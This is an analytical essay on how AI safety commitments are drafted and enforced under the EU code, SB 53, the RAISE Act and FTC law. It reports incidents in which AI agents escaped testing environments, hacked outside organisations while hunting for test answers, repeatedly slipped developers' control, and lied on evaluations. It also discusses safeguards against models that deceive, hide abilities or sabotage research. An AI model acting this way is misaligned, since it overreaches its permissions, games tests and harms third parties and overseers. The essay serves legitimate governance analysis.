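Much therefore depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted, since the word appears throughout the chapter. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Adversarial pressure includes attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. An ISO/IEC standard could not use this wording, because ISO/IEC bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong".

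The code includes a glossary to limit how loosely its terms can be read. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Including" introduces a minimum, so a company can't treat robustness as one option among many. A recital also calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each measure in light of its aim. Under these rules, a provider whose filter stops only the crudest attacks would have trouble calling it appropriate, even though no measure sets a pass mark.

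The definition of "best practice" is a weaker point, because it means whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. The chapter's chairs assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, so a handful of competitors could set much of the test for themselves, which is what Hand refused to let tugboat owners do. The drafters partly anticipated this by defining the state of the art as going beyond best practice and recognising in a recital that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art.

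Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define their own tiers of systemic risk and decide which risks are acceptable, much as providers do under the draft standard on risk management. But the tiers must be measurable, at least one must be higher than the model has reached, and each signatory must justify how its criteria keep the risk acceptable. The signatory includes this justification in its safety framework, which it sends unredacted to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. Unlike a certification auditor, an official who finds the criteria too lax can object to the reasoning.

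### How a promise to whistleblowers became an example

Over several drafts of the chapter, negotiators sometimes changed how strong a promise was but kept its subject. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers. Under it, signatories would not retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and would tell workers every year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed.

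In the final text, Measure 8.3 requires signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture". Not retaliating against whistleblowers is the last of seven "examples of indicators" of such a culture. The measure describes retaliation in detail, covering dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and bad performance reviews, but signatories no longer promise to refrain from any of these. If the drafters had introduced the list with "including", the code's glossary would have made every item a minimum. A signatory that punished a whistleblower could now argue that the other six indicators showed it had a healthy culture. A purposive reading would make that argument hard to win, though not impossible.

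Companies had pressed for a lighter text overall. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission published in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to provisions that it considered overly complex, inflexible or "beyond AI Act requirements". The submission does not prove that lobbying changed this clause. The chapter's chairs mention "challenging legal constraints" on their drafting, and an EU directive, which the Code leaves untouched, already protects whistleblowers. But the chairs also thought that existing protections left gaps, and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for reports about AI, which it has since launched.

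### How a study turned Measure 8.1 into a checklist

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU Publications Office released in October, examines how Commitment 8 should be interpreted and what providers should do first. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

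The study uses three methods that European lawyers normally apply to legislation. A literal reading starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, a systematic reading draws on the surrounding text and related law, and a teleological (or purposive) reading relies on the clause's purpose. The study also uses two principles of EU law. Proportionality means not demanding more than the aim requires, and *effet utile* means preferring a reading that gives a clause some practical effect. By applying these methods and principles to a voluntary code, the study treats the signatories' promises much like law.

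Measure 8.1 requires companies to "clearly define" four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. Companies divide these among their staff and boards to suit their structure. The measure also describes one arrangement under which it is "presumed to be fulfilled".

Suppose a large provider puts its head of research in charge of monitoring the risks of the models that the research team builds. On a literal reading, the company can't use the presumption, which requires an executive who does not also run research or product development. But it may still have met the measure, since the presumption is only one way of doing so and the head of research's responsibilities are clear. A systematic reading is less favourable to the company, because Measure 8.3 treats independence for risk staff as a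 sign of a healthy culture. A purposive reading is less favourable still, because the role exists so that someone can challenge the people who want to release a model, and the head of research is one of them. The measure relaxes the rule for small companies, and proportionality might excuse a start-up with 20 employees, but proportionality would do little for a large provider.

From this analysis and from practice in other safety-critical industries, the study derives priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The measure lends itself to this treatment because its presumption already has definite conditions. Rewritten as questions, they would be roughly these:

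- Which board committee or independent body oversees the management of systemic risk?
- Which executives in charge of research or products own the risks that their work creates?
- Which executive supports and monitors risk management, and does that person have no responsibility for research or products?
- Who gives the board assurance that the process works, and does an internal audit team support them?

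An official can answer most of these from an organisation chart and a few job descriptions. That makes the measure easier to enforce than "clearly define responsibilities", but a company could fill in four names and change nothing else. Measure 8.2 partly guards against this by requiring suitable staff, money, information and computing power for those four roles.

The checklist is not binding, but a recital requires readers to interpret the chapter in accordance with "any AI Office guidance", and the AI Office is part of the Commission department responsible for the study. It is debatable whether the study counts as guidance, so a signatory that departs from the checklist would be wise to record its reasons.

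### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected providers to have signed the Code already or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is how officials see it, they are judging all providers against the Code, although non-signatories only have to comply with the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk also received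 questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the companies.

The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that answers these letters with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that exaggerates how well it follows the Code in its reply therefore takes a legal risk that it would not take in a survey or a blog post.

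The first hard case came from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent both companies requests for information. The AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

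In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked for full enforcement of the Code and pointed out that its most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves.

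As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had opened no formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. The Code is worded more broadly. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and a recital includes development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore have broken its promise under the Code during a test that the Act does not cover. The Commission would then struggle to punish it, since the Code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act. The Commission's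 best argument is probably that a provider's legal duty to assess systemic risk covers how it develops a model as well as how it sells one. If the Commission opens a case, the question of whether the Act applies may come before any question about the word "appropriate".

### The White House pledges of 2023

American companies have made similar promises with no such law behind them. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The three-page document covers subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and labelling AI-generated images and audio.

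The commitments covered less than the publicity suggested. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company could therefore honour every commitment without doing anything about the products it was already selling.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the document, and checks each company against them using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

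A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly.

### Were the vaguer pledges kept less often?

Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, but their scores don't show that companies neglected the vaguest pledges. The middle column of the table below is a rough judgement based on the wording of each pledge.

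| Pledge | Wording | Companies that got the point |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing safety standards and practices | Specific | 16 of 16 |
| Cover a list of named risks when attacking one's own models to test them | Specific | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Fairly specific | 1 or 2 of 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 of 16 |

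The last two pledges come from the same sentence, which the researchers single out as especially vague, yet six times as many companies got the point for one as for the other. Results for the specific pledges vary just as much. Effort and secrecy seem to explain more of this variation than wording does. Every company got the point for joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by a government institute, and membership required little work. Few companies want to disclose how they monitor for insider threats, since that could help potential thieves.

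(The uncertain figure in the table is due to Palantir. The paper's text names Anthropic as the only company with an insider programme, while its table of scores credits Palantir too. The same discrepancy explains why the average for protecting models from theft is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results.)

Vague wording made the scoring harder. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, and the researchers name ambiguity as a core reason. Their agreement rate of 75.6% is less impressive than it looks, because about half of all scores were positive, and two people who each marked half the scores positive at random would have agreed about half the time.

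Vague wording may also have raised some scores. Where the White House had not explained what it wanted, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta might not have earned the point if the pledge had been more exact, such as a pledge to detect and report a certain type of material.

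The study therefore can't show whether companies kept vague pledges less often. Finding out would require inspectors with access to internal records. For some pledges, such as "advancing privacy", which has no clear point of completion, the inspectors would first have to decide what counts as keeping them.

### The "morally binding" pledge of 2026

In September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the commitment's four points include "robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, assessments by outsiders, and an independent board-level committee to review internal reports on those controls.

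The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement, which President Trump called "morally binding". A regulator or customer could still sue a company that made false claims about its safety work, but they would have to rely on a separate law.

The board committee promised in the pact closely resembles the one in Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, and some companies have promised both. The AI Office can ask a company that signed the Code to name the committee's members, request documents, and fine the company for misleading answers. The pact gives no American official similar powers, so outsiders will learn about the committees mainly from what the companies choose to publish.

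## What happens when the law holds a company to its own safety framework?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) goes further than the White House pact. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can fine a company for breaking a rule the company wrote.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on what a framework requires. The evidence so far is the laws, public disputes over a few sentences in OpenAI's documents, and a lawsuit that relies on older laws. All of it concerns AI, except for a comparison with privacy policies.

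### How SB 53 works

The Act's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold measures the computing used in training, so a very capable model that took less computing to train falls outside the Act. From January 2027, a state department has to recommend each year whether to update the definition.

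A large developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using its own models internally. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

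In the terms used for ISO standards, this is a requirement with self-set criteria that covers a whole document. Suppose three companies each test their models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and each publishes a different sentence about models that fail:

- "We will not release the model until two outside experts have approved its safeguards."
- "We intend to seek outside review of the safeguards."
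- "We may seek outside review where appropriate."

Each company then releases a model that failed, without outside review. The first has plainly broken its framework. To act against the second, the state would have to argue that the company never had the intention it described, or that it dropped the intention without updating the framework. The third has done what it said. But all three have probably met the duty to publish a framework on outside review, because each described its approach.

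The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The Act does not explain how to count violations.

The Act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But the exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still be liable for failing to follow it.

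A company has to review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the Act sets no standard that the justification must meet. A company could therefore try to drop a safeguard the day before releasing a model and tell the public four weeks later. The Attorney General could reply that a company has to comply with its published framework until it publishes a new one. That seems the better reading of a law meant to create transparency, but the text doesn't settle the point.

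Earlier drafts were stricter. One would have required audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to a California State Assembly analysis, this requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. The final Act has no audit requirement. Amendments listed in a later Assembly analysis cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception.

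Without auditors, the state depends heavily on insiders to report violations. If an employee who works on serious safety risks tells the Attorney General about a violation, SB 53 forbids the developer to retaliate. This is a firm duty, whereas the EU code's language about whistleblowers is an example.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's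 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

The two states use nearly the same sentence for the main duty. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject. The current New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. A company that wrote only "we may seek outside review where appropriate" would have more trouble in New York, because an official could object that the sentence contains no detail. But New York still doesn't require the detail to include any particular safeguard.

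New York also has a regulator that can fill some of the gaps. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations under the Act, and that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York law lacks California's whistleblower protections. On 17 November the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

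### The older law on deceptive claims

American regulators could punish some broken safety promises long before either Act. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. States have similar laws.

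Privacy policies are the closest precedent. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used Section 5 against companies that published a privacy policy and then handled people's data differently. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken an earlier FTC order about its privacy promises. The earlier order mattered because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5.

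| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Section 5 (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does a company have to publish a framework?** | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No |
| **What can it be liable for?** | Breaking its framework, or misleading people about its compliance | The same | Misleading consumers, in any document or advertisement |
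| **Who enforces it?** | Attorney General | Attorney General, and the Department of Financial Services for registration and fees | FTC |
| **What is the penalty for breaking the framework?** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Usually an order first, with fines for breaking the order |

The new state laws make a case easier to prove. Under Section 5, the FTC has to show that a broken promise misled consumers about something important to them, which is difficult when the promise concerns how a company tests unreleased models. Under SB 53, showing that the company did not comply with its own framework is enough. But Section 5 also covers blog posts, interviews and advertisements, where companies may make bolder claims than in a document their lawyers wrote for a regulator.

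Under all of these laws, "will" exposes a company to more risk than "may".

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public argument about SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, rated it High for cybersecurity capability. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. OpenAI chose it as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was that capable, though it had no definitive proof.

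OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links levels of capability to safeguards. A High rating for cybersecurity calls for several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, argued that the High rating was enough to trigger these safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the safety report, OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that the rating alone was enough, and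 it promised to clarify it in later versions.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. Nolan's account of the framework ties the misalignment safeguards to a High rating and to large-scale internal use, and doesn't mention autonomy as a further condition. OpenAI's promise to make the autonomy condition "more explicit" also suggests that readers would have had to infer much of it.

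OpenAI's reading makes more sense given the clause's purpose. The clause is meant to guard against a model that copies itself out of the company's control or sabotages research, and a model would probably need persistence as well as hacking skill to do either. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. On its reading, the safeguards stay off while the company can't measure the autonomy that would trigger them. That is hard to reconcile with its cyber rating, where it assumed the worst because it couldn't be sure.

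Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the model might have met the extra condition. The evidence in the safety report points both ways:

- OpenAI's own simulated hacking exercises require long chains of steps, and the model completed 12 of 15, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis.
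- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a separate set of multi-stage hacking scenarios, and it solved none of them.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion drawn from the substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

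OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had met the stricter reading anyway. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

If the Attorney General had sued, a judge would have had to choose between the two readings. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, but it has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework.

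If the note in the safety report added a condition to the framework, it may have been a material modification, and OpenAI would have had 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification. The company had no duty to publish a new version if the note only explained what the framework had always meant. A company in this position has good reason to call the change a clarification, because a new condition would not excuse what it did under the old text.

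### When is a model "Critical"?

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which also prompted the European Commission's questions, involved two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

The Preparedness Framework has a higher rating, Critical. When a model reaches it, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes two ways in which a model can qualify:

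- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading covered the incident. The models had worked through a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. But he also saw a defense for OpenAI, because "all severity levels" might mean that a model has to find even the most serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the models had done so.

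As Nolan describes it, the second route does not depend on severity. The argument would instead be about whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and the attack was new enough. One successful attack is weaker evidence for the first route, which requires success against many systems.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. It said it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report.

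The promise to halt is also weaker than Calvin's description of it. The quoted words require OpenAI only to have "specified" safeguards before development can continue, whereas Calvin said it must implement them. A company could specify safeguards, resume development and still be building those safeguards months later, though other parts of the policy may require more.

OpenAI had said in February that the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The models in this incident had reportedly worked on their own for days, so the safeguards seemed to apply even under OpenAI's own narrow reading.

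### The risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

By July it was less clear that SB 53 covered the Preparedness Framework, because in May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the new legal requirements. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model in four categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each.

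Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that none of OpenAI's next three major releases came with any tiers. These were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 and said the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance.

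This allegation is much easier to check than the one in February, because it depends on whether the safety reports contain the tiers, not on what "in conjunction with" adds to a sentence. OpenAI could say that it assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, with their results, by the time it releases a model. The company's best answer may be that its published assessments cover the same material in substance. That would be hard to argue for loss of control if, as the Midas Project says, the assessments left it out.

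The maximum fine depends on how violations are counted. If each of the three releases is one violation, the maximum is $3 million. If each missing tier is one, there are 12 violations and the maximum is $12 million. Either fine would be tiny beside OpenAI's value of $730 billion. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, uses that figure in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* to argue that the penalties deter very little. A ruling that OpenAI had broken the law might worry its customers and investors more than the fine.

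Having two documents also makes it unclear which promises are binding. OpenAI told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. An Attorney General could use this statement to argue that SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework too. The Act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit. OpenAI could reply that the Act requires "a" framework and that the newer document is one. If OpenAI is right, the Preparedness Framework's pledge to halt development at the Critical level is not enforceable under SB 53.

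### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced a penalty case under SB 53 over either of the Midas Project's complaints. In February, his office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

The Hugging Face attack got a stronger response. In late September, California Attorney General Bonta's office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of a formal investigation (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, the press reported an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued OpenAI in November. He also accused the company of obstructing his investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer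 hacking spree* (2026).

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its title page the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

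The state has good reasons to start with the older laws. They cover what OpenAI told the public in any form, so the state doesn't have to establish which document is the legal framework. A nuisance claim can also lead to an order to change how the company tests its models, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules may not have helped much either. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt in the attack. The late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as an incident even if nobody is injured, but the state would have to prove the deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

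The lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful with voluntary policies too. A company can leave its firmest promises out of the document it publishes for SB 53, but if it makes them in a voluntary policy, a state may still cite them as evidence that the company misled the public.

### Do companies promise less when the law can enforce it?

Companies that can be fined for breaking their safety commitments have a reason to make those commitments vaguer. The best evidence that this happens comes from Anthropic, which supported SB 53. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments to add specified safeguards, or pause, when a model reached certain capabilities. Gallagher reports that Anthropic did not use this policy to comply with SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate and much less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines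 tiers of risk but, in her account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the commitment to pause from the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly moved promises between documents or dropped them, which is a larger change than replacing "will" with "may". The table lists these changes in order, with an earlier case from xAI.

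| Date | What the company did | Reason given | Could SB 53 explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on a test, a week after setting a limit of 50% for release. | The limit did not apply to a model for coding. | Hardly, since the governor had not yet signed the bill. |
| Around the end of 2025 | Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework. | To comply with the new law. | It explains why the document exists, but not by itself why it promises so little. |
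| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. | Pressure on its risk assessments, and competition. | Not directly, if the compliance framework was by then the binding document. |
| May 2026 | OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. | To show how its practices match legal requirements. | It explains why the document exists. |

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

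Both explanations would make sense even if SB 53 had never passed. In July 2024, more than a year before California passed the law, the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The EU's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, so a change that followed new legislation might not be due to SB 53. And as models approach a threshold, a promise that once required nothing of a company can become hard to keep. The order of events alone isn't enough to determine which of these causes was responsible.

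If fear of enforcement were the main cause, the binding documents should have become softer while the voluntary ones stayed firm. Anthropic's decision to publish a thin framework for the law fits this pattern, but its removal of the pause commitment from its voluntary policy does not. OpenAI's case is mixed. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's document for regulators covers loss of control, which its older voluntary policy does not, so on that subject the company committed to more in the legal text. Internal drafts, or lawyers' comments on them, would be much better evidence of the cause than the dates of the changes.

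Google DeepMind's dispute was over how to apply an existing promise. Its Frontier Safety Framework commits it to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. The words "meaningful" and "material" left Google room to say, without softening a verb, that the earlier evaluations still applied.

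xAI's limit of 50% had no such flexibility, so outsiders could see at once that a score of 71.9% exceeded it. Under SB 53 the number would have given the Attorney General an unusually simple case, unless a court accepted that the limit did not cover coding models. That is useful to the public, but it also shows why a company's lawyers might advise against publishing a number.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical rules. This is a reasonable argument against writing specific safeguards into a statute. But it is less convincing as a case for letting each company decide how much to promise, since a regulator could set a minimum and revise it.

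The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but they could no longer avoid a safeguard in the minimum standards by writing "may". The bill leaves much to the office, which would have to decide what it takes to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

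## Which drafting choices resist nominal compliance?

Precise wording helps prevent nominal compliance. OpenAI and its critics could argue about one unclear phrase in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but anyone could see that a score of 71.9% was above xAI's limit of 50%. However, companies have also found ways to meet very precise clauses without doing what the drafters wanted.

Most of the evidence comes from fields such as accounting, factory pollution and clinical trials, and applies to AI by analogy. The main exception is UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, which depend on AI.

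### Precise rules and open standards

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, because legislators have decided in advance how fast is too fast. A law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides that question afterwards. Because ISO documents are also called standards, "open standard" is a clearer name for a law like the second one.

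A fixed rule such as a speed limit is easy to check, since police need only a speed gun, and drivers know how fast they may go. But a limit of 50 allows a driver to do 49 in thick fog and forbids 52 on an empty road, which is the wrong result in both cases. Companies can also arrange their affairs to fall just within a rule. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan (1991) called this "creative compliance" in an article on British companies that kept debts off their balance sheets, for example by putting them in businesses that narrowly escaped the legal definition of a subsidiary.

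An open-ended standard, such as "reasonable care", is harder to comply with in name only because a court can ask whether the company's conduct served the law's purpose. But a company can call almost anything reasonable until a court rules otherwise.

Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write than open-ended standards, because legislators have to work out the right answer in advance, but less work each time somebody applies them. Rules are therefore better suited to conduct that happens often and in much the same way. On this argument, precise clauses suit hiring tools, which many employers use for similar decisions, better than they suit the training of the most capable models, which few companies do.

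Even precise rules become hard to check when there are too many of them. John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home inspections in the 1990s, when American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules to apply and Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards. The Australian ratings were more consistent. No American inspector could check every rule, so inspectors tended to concentrate on different ones.

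### LabMD and the order nobody could enforce

Vague wording is most dangerous when someone faces a penalty for disobeying it. At LabMD, an American medical laboratory, someone broke company policy by installing the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, which exposed a file of patients' personal information. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information, with safeguards appropriate to the company's size and activities.

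In *LabMD, Inc. v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unlawful, but still threw out the FTC's order. The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce it. The FTC's expert would testify that every reasonable security programme includes some measure, "x", which LabMD's programme lacked, and LabMD's equally qualified expert would disagree. Because the order did not mention x, a judge could not tell which expert had read it correctly, and the FTC could not prove a violation.

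If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC might then ask for y and later z, until the court was managing the company. Penalties could reach $41,484 per violation or per day, and the judges thought imposing them for disobeying such a vague command could deny LabMD due process.

The FTC had already used "shall" in its order, so a stronger verb would not have helped. The judges suggested that a narrower order, requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs, would have been easy to enforce.

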